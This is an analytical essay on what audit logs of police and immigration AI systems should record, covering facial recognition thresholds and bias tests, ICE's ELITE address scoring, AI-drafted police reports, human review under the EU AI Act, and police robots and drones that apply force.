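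The published rows show why the watchlist version matters. Six of the seven sessions from 27 to 29 November used a list of 4,867 people. The morning session on 28 November used a list of 4,868, and its single alert led to an arrest or other disposal. Somebody may have added one person and later removed them, or made a typing error. With a dated digest for each version of the list, an auditor could at least tell whether the list had changed.

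The rows also show no incorrect alerts, but one short session is weak evidence of accuracy. If the true rate were 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, a session with 450 faces would have a 64% chance of producing none. Together, the eight published rows cover 7,512 faces. If each face carried the same independent risk, the absence of false alerts among them would suggest with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 2,500. The count of faces may be too high, though. In the laboratory's test of a live system, the software occasionally logged the same person more than once during one walk, for instance on two cameras, and the analysts had to combine those appearances.

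In a later trial, the Home Office scanned thousands of ferry passengers at Holyhead over three days in February 2026 against a list of 6,535 people and found no matches, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. Two people were still arrested during the operation, and the Home Office did not say how the arrests related to the system. This left an even larger gap, which a case record would have filled by showing whether the software played any part.

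Producing the full record would be feasible. During the laboratory's test of a live system, the software saved the approximate times of each appearance, the video, the watchlists, both face images, the identity of the best match and the score. These cover much of the table, but not the configuration or the authorisation. However, in an equality assessment for the pilot, the Home Office said it would delete all personal data from an alert as soon as practicable and within 24 hours, though it might keep anonymous demographic data about false alerts. If the person complained two days later, the images and the score would already have been deleted.

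### Why the threshold and version must be in the log

The published row gives a threshold of 0.64 but omits the name of the software, which is important for interpreting the alert. Greenberg, in *Live Facial Recognition To Be Trialled At UK Border*, reported that the trial would use equipment from South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police. South Wales Police has used NEC's NeoFace, so the trial may have used it too.

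Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested version 4 of NeoFace for the National Physical Laboratory. The government factsheet's worst-case rate of 1 false alert in 6,000, for a list of 10,000 images, comes from this test. Computer Weekly reported that the rate applies at a threshold of 0.60. Earlier versions had averaged 1 in 1,000 against lists of only 2,000 to 4,000. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list while they remain rare, so the earlier versions would have produced about 15 to 30 times as many against the same list. The comparison is rough because the tests differed, but it shows that the name "NeoFace" in a log indicates little about the false alert rate without a version number.

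Small changes in the threshold also affected the number of false matches. With a list of about 178,000 images, the testers saw no false matches at 0.64 or above and eight between 0.60 and 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. ID Tech Wire reported that at 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely than Asian or white people to set off a false match. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told MPs that the results were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

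The National Physical Laboratory has since tested three other products. Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 was the software used to search the Police National Database when it was tested in October 2025. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers the product that the Home Office chose for a new national service, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a live system.

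All three tests used images of the same 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs. For searches where the person was not in the reference set, the table gives the percentage that returned a false match, by that person's ethnicity and gender.

| Person in the search image | Cognitec 0.85 | Cognitec 0.80 | Cognitec 0.70 | Idemia 2,010 | Corsight 55 | Corsight 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
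| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 0.00% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 6.7% | 0.22% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 3.6% | 0.20% | 1.76% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 0.17% | 1.20% |

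The columns can't be used to rank the products, because each product has its own scale of scores and Corsight had to find faces in street video while the others searched good photographs. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Only three volunteers had false alerts at Corsight's threshold of 55, and the ethnic differences in the Idemia column are not statistically significant. In Cognitec's results at 0.80, the rate for white people is significantly lower than the rates for Asian and Black people. The gap between Black women and Black men is also significant, but the difference between Asian and Black people is not.

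Each product also had settings at which the testers found no false matches: 0.90 for Cognitec, 3,052 or more for Idemia, and 63 for Corsight. Strict settings can miss correct matches, however. At 0.90, Cognitec's software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of the Black men. Idemia's found every correct match and no false ones at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. Most of the test pictures were clear, and the laboratory notes that blurred or badly lit images may need a different threshold.

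An auditor who knows only that a search used "the national system" can't tell how much weight a match deserved. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results says that, at the police's operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database, but it does not give the threshold. In the tests, the software achieved that rate at thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.70, but the false match rate for Black women was 38.5% at 0.75 and 71.6% at 0.70.

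Thresholds and versions also change for reasons that have little to do with any one case. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Cognitec released the version in question in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of results for the Idemia replacement leaves any changes to the national settings to the police as a matter of operational policy. Two identical searches a month apart could therefore run under different rules, so each log would need to record the setting in force at the time.

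The log should record the size of the watchlist alongside the match threshold, because a longer list produces more false matches. At a threshold of 50, Corsight's software would wrongly match about 1 Black woman in 375 against a list of 18,000. The laboratory considers this inequitable because the rate exceeds the 1 in 1,000 that College of Policing guidance suggests. With a list of 1,800 and the same threshold, the rate falls to about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory considers the system equitable.

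As the Holyhead row shows, a threshold in a log can be interpreted only if the software is also recorded. If the software was version 4 of NeoFace, the 2023 results imply less than a 4% chance of any false alerts among 450 faces, so the single alert was probably right. Nobody has suggested that Immigration Enforcement used Cognitec's software at the port, but the same threshold of 0.64 would produce many more false alerts with it. Scaling Cognitec's results at 0.70 down to a list of 4,867 gives roughly five false alerts in 450 faces, and 0.64 would produce more.

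### How ELITE ranks an address

The ELITE system at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) produces a claim about where somebody lives, which no one can check just by looking at it, whereas a face match leaves two pictures that a person can compare. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, developed ELITE to help ICE find people it might deport. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described the system from internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony, and the site later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

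An agent using ELITE starts with a map of potential targets, according to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*. The agent can filter people by categories such as criminality and location, then draw a shape on the map to select several at once. Selecting one person opens a dossier with their name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and full address. The dossier also lists the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100.

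The score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25, according to the 404 Media extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir's surveillance tech allegedly fuels indiscriminate and violent ICE operations*. A score built from source and age is not necessarily the probability that the person lives there, even when it is given to two decimal places. According to a copy of the 404 Media article posted on Poliverso, the sources can include both the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications, as well as CLEAR, which is presumably the commercial database of personal records that Thomson Reuters sells.

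Suppose, as an invented example, that ICE agents visit a flat on a Tuesday because ELITE gives it a score of 91 for a man they want to find. The same man has an older address across town with a score of 77. On Thursday, a health agency sends a new record for the older address, which raises its score to 95. An inspector who opens the dossier on Friday will see the second address at the top and may conclude that the agents ignored the system. To avoid that mistake, someone would have to store the following on the Tuesday:

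- the agent's identity, the time, and the authorisation for the search
- the filters, the shape drawn on the map, and everyone the system returned within it
- every address it held for the man, with the source, the date of each record and its score
- the version of the scoring method, including the weight it gave to each source and to age
- the screen the agent saw, since a lower-ranked address may have been hidden or absent
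- the address the agent chose, with a reason if it was not the top one

The second item matters because agents may have chosen a neighbourhood before they chose a person. After arrests in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer testified that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas. If agents picked a street because the map showed many potential targets there, a complete record of one man's scores would explain why they knocked on his door but not why they were on his street. An inspector would also need to see where the map placed people that day, including those whose addresses later turned out to be wrong.

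Storing all this would create a sensitive archive about people ICE never visited. An agency could store less by saving each dated version of the underlying records once and having each log entry point to the version used. But it would have to keep those versions for as long as anyone might challenge a visit, even after a source had corrected or deleted its own copy.

### When the output is a police report

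Some police software writes text that an officer can reword before anyone else sees it. Axon, a US maker of body cameras and Tasers, sells Draft One, which uses a language model to draft police reports from body camera audio. The officer then edits the draft and submits it. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would give police and prosecutors more material to disclose.

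Suppose a finished report states that a man "raised his fist", the video is unclear, and the man denies it. The software may have invented the detail and the officer missed it, or the officer may have added it, from memory or to justify using force. These possibilities affect the officer's credibility very differently, but the final report is the same in each. If the software's first draft had been saved, a lawyer could compare it with the final report and see who introduced the phrase.

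California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, which makes it possible to compare the two. The official report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the draft.

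This is a better rule for machine output than the minimum in Article 12, because it preserves what the software produced before a person changed it. But the required audit trail need not include the model version, the instructions that Axon or the agency gave the model, or the drafts between the first and the last. If an officer generates a draft and then generates another, the first is kept, but the officer's final text may have come mostly from the second. Saving every generated version would close this last gap and take far less space than the video that agencies already store.

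Prosecutors have to disclose such material because the drafts may help a defendant, so the burden of disclosure is a poor reason for software to discard them. The objection still has some merit, because defence lawyers will ask for the drafts, prosecutors will have to review them, and some discrepancies will be trivial.

### Why a rerun cannot replace a stored output

Running the software again when someone complains is not a reliable substitute for storing these records. The output is y = f(x, D, s), where f is the exact software version, x is the input, D is the database or watchlist, and s is the settings, including the threshold. A rerun gives the original y only if f, x, D and s are all unchanged, and months later at least one of them has usually changed.

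The database (D) changes most often. British police can search about 19 million custody images, and each new arrest may add another. If two men who resemble the suspect enter the database in the summer, the person who came third in a search in March could come fifth in September. A rerun limited to the top four results would then omit that person. In live facial recognition, police destroy the watchlist after the operation. A stored digest would show whether a surviving copy was genuine, but no one can rebuild the list from it.

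Software updates change f, and if a company hosts the system, the agency may not know about them. Many products also depend on a model from a second company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) found that firms building on another company's language model can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance with the AI Act. The paper covers hiring software, but a police supplier that relies on another company's model could likewise have trouble establishing exactly which model generated a report in March.

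Language models add a further problem because they usually generate each word partly at random, so the same model can produce two different reports from the same recording. To reproduce a draft exactly, an agency would need the random choices as well as everything else, and even then small differences in hardware can sometimes change the result.

A rerun can still test a stored output. If an expert runs the archived software on the archived images and gets the logged score of 0.71, the log entry is probably accurate. If the expert gets 0.58 instead, there is reason to investigate, though the cause could be a false entry, a different software version or a cropped image. Without the stored score, the expert would have only the 0.58, which is below the threshold, and could not tell whether the software had ever raised the alert.

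## Recording human review and the action that followed

After the software returns a match, the system can easily record the reviewer's name, the time and a click on "confirmed". But the entry would look the same whether the reviewer had studied both faces for a minute or clicked while answering the radio. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on records of work done with AI agents, notes that keeping a log under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not fulfil the duty in Article 14 to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Janssen adds that a log can satisfy Article 12 and still not support a finding that effective oversight was possible.

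### Signs that a review was real

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), effective oversight requires that the person responsible have access to the relevant information, the power to change what happens, and intentions that fit the role. A log cannot record intentions, but it can record what information the reviewer had and what they had the power to change.

The log should first record what was on the reviewer's screen, including the images at the size and quality shown and any scores, labels and personal details beside them. A reviewer who saw only two photographs had a different task from one who also saw a score of 0.71, the words "possible match" and a list of the candidate's burglary convictions.

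Software can also automatically measure how long the reviewer took. A short review may be adequate if the two people are obviously different, and an officer in the street may have only seconds before somebody walks away. But if an operator confirmed 40 candidates in a row at three seconds each, a supervisor would have reason to recheck some of them.

The log should also record when other checks were made, because a check made after an arrest can't have supported the decision to arrest. For example, before arresting a man because of a CCTV still, a detective might check whether he was in prison on the day it was taken, whether his height fits, or whether a witness can place him elsewhere.

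Under Article 14(4), reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, treats these as three separate abilities and assesses whether a reviewer could use each of them in the time available. In live facial recognition, disregarding an alert could mean letting the person walk on. Overriding it could mean marking it as wrong so that officers further down the street don't stop the same person, and reversing it could mean releasing someone and correcting the record. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "refer to supervisor", the log should show this, because the reviewer's agreement is then weak evidence of their own judgment.

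A reviewer's rejection rate is harder to interpret. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The rejection rate is then *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones has a rejection rate of 9.9%, almost the same as the 10% rate of a reviewer who rejects one output in ten at random.

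A supervisor can tell these two people apart only by knowing the right answer for some of the matches. Later outcomes reveal a few of those answers. A force could get more by mixing test pairs of known identity into the ordinary work, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Even without such tests, a rejection rate of zero over thousands of matches would be suspicious unless the software almost never made mistakes.

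### How the machine's answer affects the reviewer

The contents of the screen matter because people judge faces differently when they already know what somebody else has concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked more than 300 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw each pair with a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed a computer or a person had made the decision. The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

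This resembles a change in the software's threshold, but it happens in the reviewer's head and nobody records it. A displayed score could plausibly have the same effect as a label, particularly if the reviewer reads 0.71 as a 71% chance that the faces match.

*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which participants saw the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. Their average accuracy improved, but they still did worse than the system would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people judged correctly without help. So a reviewer who sometimes disagrees with the system may not be catching its mistakes.

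Most of these participants were members of the public, and trained police operators may do better, but professionals are also susceptible. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) put 3,680 computer-generated lists of candidate fingerprints into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the correct print appeared. False identifications were more likely near the top of a list, and some of these errors occurred when the correct print was further down. A retrospective face search also produces a ranked list, so the log should record the order in which the reviewer saw the candidates and which ones they opened.

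An explanation from the software may not help reviewers notice when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations by having people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions from law-school admission tests. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They did not make the human and the AI more accurate together than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

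Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 participants, people checked an AI's route through a maze. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Anyone can see where a highlighted path runs into a wall, but a reviewer shown a coloured patch over somebody's cheekbones can't tell whether the cheekbones should have counted. An explanation for an address, such as "This address comes from a clinic record dated 2021", might be more useful because it gives an agent something to verify, even if it doesn't fully account for the score.

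Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the system's output may prevent more mistaken reliance on it than explaining the output does. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less. A police system could hide the score until the operator had entered a first judgement, then log both that judgement and any change to it. An auditor could then count how often operators changed their judgement to agree with the system, and how often the change was wrong.

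### Two reviewers, with an exception for police

The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may act on an identification only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover risk scores or address-finding tools. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, it does not apply yet.

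The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a wrong identification is most likely to end in an arrest. The exception applies where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself just because it is short of staff, but a member state could pass a law exempting all its forces.

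The exception may also weaken the log. Article 12 requires systems to record the people who verify a result, but it identifies them by referring to Article 14(5). If national law removes the second check, it is unclear whether the system must still record who made the first one. A state that uses the exception should explicitly require that record.

The word "separately" matters because a second review catches fewer errors when it is influenced by the first. Suppose each of two reviewers would accept one wrong match in five. If their errors were independent, both would accept only one wrong match in 25. If the second always followed the first, both would accept one in five, and the log would still contain two approvals. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, partly because the wrong matches that reach them tend to show people who look alike.

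In Britain, retrospective searches already go through two people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an operator verifies a match and then passes it to the investigating officer. The officer knows that the operator has accepted the match, so the two checks are not separate in the sense of Article 14(5). They can still complement each other if the operator compares the faces and the officer knows to find out where the suspect was at the time of the offence.

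### A minimum record of the interaction

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a minimum record of how people and an AI system work together. It argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough for Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was doing what. The table applies the headings of its proposed record to an invented burglary investigation.

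| Item in the proposed record | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | Operator passes a candidate to the detective at 11:20; sergeant approves an arrest at 15:40 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: a lead to investigate. Observed: the only ground given for the arrest |
| Oversight checkpoints | Operator compares the faces at 11:14; detective does not open the images |
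| Repair episodes | Operator finds a clearer still at 12:05 and searches again; the candidate falls from first to fourth |
| Grounding signals | Detective's request for an arrest calls the candidate "identified", where the operator had written "possible" |
| Owner of the final decision | The sergeant |

An ordinary log of this case would show a valid search, a confirmed candidate and an approved arrest. The fuller record shows that the detective misunderstood the operator and that the sergeant may never have heard about the second search. The most useful part of the record is probably the contrast between the match's declared and observed roles. A match may be only a lead under a force's policy, but the log can show whether anyone opened other evidence before requesting an arrest.

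*Agentic process evidence* illustrates its proposal with a made-up hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. Neither example involves police, and they do not establish that auditors with this record would find more errors. But the proposal goes further than common security practice. A standard from the software security group OWASP, which the paper quotes, requires audit logs to record the approver, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Those four entries would not show an auditor what the approver had understood.

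### What British inspectors found

The British government has relied on human review to protect people from a known flaw in its software. Tests found that the Cognitec algorithm made more false matches for some ethnic groups. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public from this bias. The Home Office still asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine the matter with support from the Forensic Science Regulator.

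The inspectorate's report, published on 11 November 2026, covered retrospective but not live facial recognition at police forces and the National Crime Agency. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports inspectors' findings on police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate investigative action. Some users had also submitted blurred images or images with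 several faces, which made the results less reliable.

"Some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority, so these findings do not show how often a weak review leads to a wrongful arrest. They do undermine the assurance that working practices protect the public, because that protection depends on investigators knowing they must make further checks. The second of the two British checks is apparently missing in some cases, and the algorithm still wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often.

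The inspectors criticized how forces use the technology, not the decision to use it. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

CaraComp also lists missing records among the inspectors' findings. That criticism seems to have come from Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Responding to the report, she said police were not logging their retrospective searches, so people might become suspects without learning why.

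The ICO's audits provide better evidence on records. The regulator made 107 recommendations to five forces and 29 to the Metropolitan Police. In a report on 18 August 2026, it gave mixed findings and told forces to keep clear records, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine also listed record keeping among the areas that needed attention. The number of recommendations is a poor guide to how serious the problems were, because one might concern a missing training certificate and another a database that nobody checks.

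The audits covered different technologies. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the regulator examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police because the force was not using live facial recognition, and Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the audit over possible problems with accuracy and bias. The regulator noted that the South Wales and Gwent forces had human oversight in place, according to Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*. That audit looked at governance, such as training, retention and impact assessments.

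This may explain why the regulator's account of human review sounds more reassuring than the inspectorate's. An auditor can learn from the procedures that somebody has to check each match, but would need records of individual reviews to find the investigator who did not know what the check was for.

### The arrests in Woodburn

A court in Oregon had to consider a series of decisions that began with a map and ended with an arrest. On 30 October 2025, US immigration agents stopped a van carrying farmworkers in Woodburn and detained the people inside. One of them, a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A, became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over warrantless arrests.

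The officer who testified that agents had found target-rich areas with ELITE also said that the tool might give an address a score of 100% and still be wrong. After agents detained the woman, they scanned her face with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph with government databases. It returned two names for her, both wrong, according to testimony that 404 Media reported in January 2026.

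US law lets immigration officers arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get one. The federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard evidence that agents in Oregon were making these arrests without deciding whether escape was likely, and in February 2026 he issued a preliminary injunction ordering them to stop. The ruling therefore depended on a judgement that officers had to make about each person, which neither piece of software could make for them.

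A decision log for the woman's arrest would have needed several links to show whether the agents had made that judgement:

- from the ELITE map, as the agents saw it that day, to the choice of Woodburn
- from that choice to the van, with the facts that made the agents suspect the people in it
- from each face scan to the photograph, the name returned and the agent's assessment of it
- from what the agents knew about the woman to their reasons for thinking she was in the country unlawfully and likely to escape
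- from those reasons to the arrest, with the time of each and of any warrant

The second link is the easiest to lose. A map can show that many potential targets live in a town, but it gives no reason to suspect the passengers in a particular vehicle. If the agents had no other reason to suspect them, a complete log would have shown that.

Both face scans belong in the record because they contradict each other. If the app or the agent had kept only the second, a supervisor would have seen one name and no sign of the conflict. The record also needs the time of each scan. A scan made after agents have detained someone cannot have justified the detention, though a report written that evening might give the impression that it did.

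### Linking each alert to its outcome

The action that follows a review can show whether the review was right, but only if someone links that action to the review. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police counted 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests. The false alert rate was 0.0003%. The table shows which questions readers can answer from these totals.

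| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a passing face cause a false alert? | 10 false alerts ÷ about 3.3 million faces | 0.0003% |
| How often was an alert wrong? | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.5% |
| How many arrests were there per correct alert? | 962 ÷ 2,067 | 0.47 |
| How often did a false alert lead to a stop? | Stops after false alerts ÷ 10 | Needs linked records |
| How often did officers stop someone and then let them go? | Stops without further action ÷ all stops | Needs linked records |
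| How often did reviewers reject a correct alert? | Correct alerts rejected ÷ all correct alerts | Needs follow-up of rejected alerts |

The first two results describe the same ten errors, but one is more than a thousand times as large as the other. The first is useful to someone worried about walking past the cameras, and the second to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. The third result is a ratio of totals, so it may include arrests made for reasons unconnected with the alert, such as carrying a knife. Nobody can identify those arrests without linked records.

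Differing definitions of "match" can distort such figures still more. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland had 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or 2%. The HMICFRS figure of 74% is 37 times as high. Scottish officers may have searched with worse images, but it seems more likely that one figure counts matches a person confirmed and the other counts searches that returned any plausible face. If each search were linked to its outcome, both organisations could publish both numbers.

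Mistaken stops are the outcomes a police force is most likely to leave unrecorded. An arrest generates paperwork, but an officer who stops the wrong woman, apologises and lets her go after three minutes may write nothing. The log should record that stop, including its length, any search or use of force, and how the officer discovered the mistake. It also has to accept later entries. If police arrest a man in March and he proves in June that he was abroad at the time, the match would need a new label, with the old one still visible.

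Claims that no mistakes have happened depend on this sort of follow-up. Computer Weekly reported a police statement that facial recognition had led to no wrongful arrests in South Wales. That may well be true, but a force can only know it by tracing every arrest that began with a match, including those where prosecutors dropped the case. The Metropolitan Police said that its Croydon pilot had produced "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* pointed out that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim.

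Records of whom officers chose to scan can also be used to compare scan rates between ethnic groups. In 2025, South Wales officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). On these figures, someone from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely to be scanned as a white person. With arrests as the baseline, the ratio is about two and a half.

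Arrest figures may reflect whom police choose to watch, so the smaller ratio is not necessarily the fairer one. Neither ratio proves that an individual officer discriminated, but both gave the force enough reason to review its approach. Nobody could have calculated them if officers had logged only the scans that found a match.

### Box-ticking and the monitoring of staff

Officers could reasonably object that these requirements would add paperwork without improving decisions. If the software requires a tick beside "I have considered other evidence", people will tick it whether or not they have, and the log will then contain a false assurance where it used to contain nothing. They may also run dozens of searches a week, and describing each review would leave less time for the review itself.

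The software can automatically record much of the review, including what it displayed, when the reviewer opened each image and when they decided. It can also link to the prison record or video that a detective opened, which is better evidence than a ticked box and quicker to produce. The reviewer would then perhaps need to write only a first judgement and a sentence on why they accepted or rejected the match. A force could ask for longer notes only when the match is about to lead to an arrest or a home search.

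Monitoring is a harder problem, because a log that shows how carefully people review matches also records their performance. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that logged use of its AI product by client organisation rather than by individual. Identifying individual reviewers would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy. Police officers have a weaker claim to anonymity when they use powers of arrest, but they can still object if a manager ranks them by how many seconds they spend on each match.

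Ranking reviewers would also make the review records less reliable as evidence. Reviewers who knew that managers counted short reviews against them could leave the image open without looking at it, and those with a target for rejections could reject a few matches at random. A force could avoid some of this by giving supervisors figures for whole teams and opening an individual's record only after a complaint, a mistaken stop or a failed test pair. Reviewers should also be able to see their own results, since they are unlikely to get better at spotting wrong matches if they never learn which ones they missed.

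## When a machine applies force

Some police machines can apply force by exploding, firing a projectile or releasing gas. With a remote-controlled machine, a person watches through a camera and triggers each use of force. An autonomous machine uses data from its sensors to select a target and apply force. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that a person may switch on an autonomous weapon, but no human operator approves or reviews the target before it fires.

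A machine can apply force autonomously without advanced software. In August 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, told the United Nations General Assembly about a German system that released tear gas automatically if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. By contrast, a sophisticated drone may fly itself to an address but fire only on its pilot's command. The log therefore has to record which functions were automatic when force was used.

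### What police have used

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was the first known case of US police using a robot to kill someone. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options he saw would have put officers in grave danger, and that his team had devised the plan in about 20 minutes. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

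San Francisco tried to write a rule in advance. A 2021 California law required police to get political approval for their military equipment, and the city's police asked for permission to use robots for lethal force. On 29 November 2022, the Board of Supervisors agreed by eight votes to three. The policy covered imminent threats to life that officers could not deal with by other means, and only a few senior officers could approve it. A week later, after protests, the board barred police from using robots for lethal force and sent the question back to a committee.

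Police have had more freedom with weapons meant to injure or incapacitate. North Dakota allowed police drones to carry such weapons in 2015, and police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in February 2024. Axon announced a drone armed with a Taser in 2022 but paused the project when most of the company's ethics board resigned.

Haiti uses armed drones on a much larger scale. Since March 2025, a government task force of police and foreign contractors has attacked gangs with explosive drones, mostly in Port-au-Prince. The contractors work for Vectus Global, Erik Prince's private military company. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) explains that the pilot wears a headset showing the view from the drone until it explodes, so these are remote-controlled weapons. The campaign was still under way in December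 2026, and Salvadoran troops who had arrived in October were also using explosive drones.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations by 21 January 2026, an average of almost nine per operation, according to Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). Sixty of the dead, including 17 children, reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. The toll on bystanders seems to have fallen since. The UN's office in Haiti counted 69 people outside the gangs among drone victims in the first quarter of 2026, and nine killed or injured in the second, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026). Il Post attributes a recent slowdown in the strikes to the gangs' retreat from central neighbourhoods.

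A cleric told Il Post that the drones had helped police capture a strategic post near Kenscoff, an area where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August. But the Miami Herald reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, considered most of the strikes up to September 2025 "likely unlawful under international human rights law".

### The test for police force

*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014) sets out the conditions that a killing by police must meet under human rights law. It must have a basis in published law, and its only legitimate aim is to save someone from death or serious injury. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less would work, that police use no more force than they need, and that the threat is immediate, "a matter of seconds, not hours". It must also be proportionate, so police may not kill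 a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if shooting is the only way to stop the escape.

Heyns adds a duty of precaution, which covers the planning before force is used. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers shot suspected terrorists because they honestly but mistakenly believed the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights did not fault the soldiers for acting on that belief, but found a violation in how the authorities had controlled and organised the operation.

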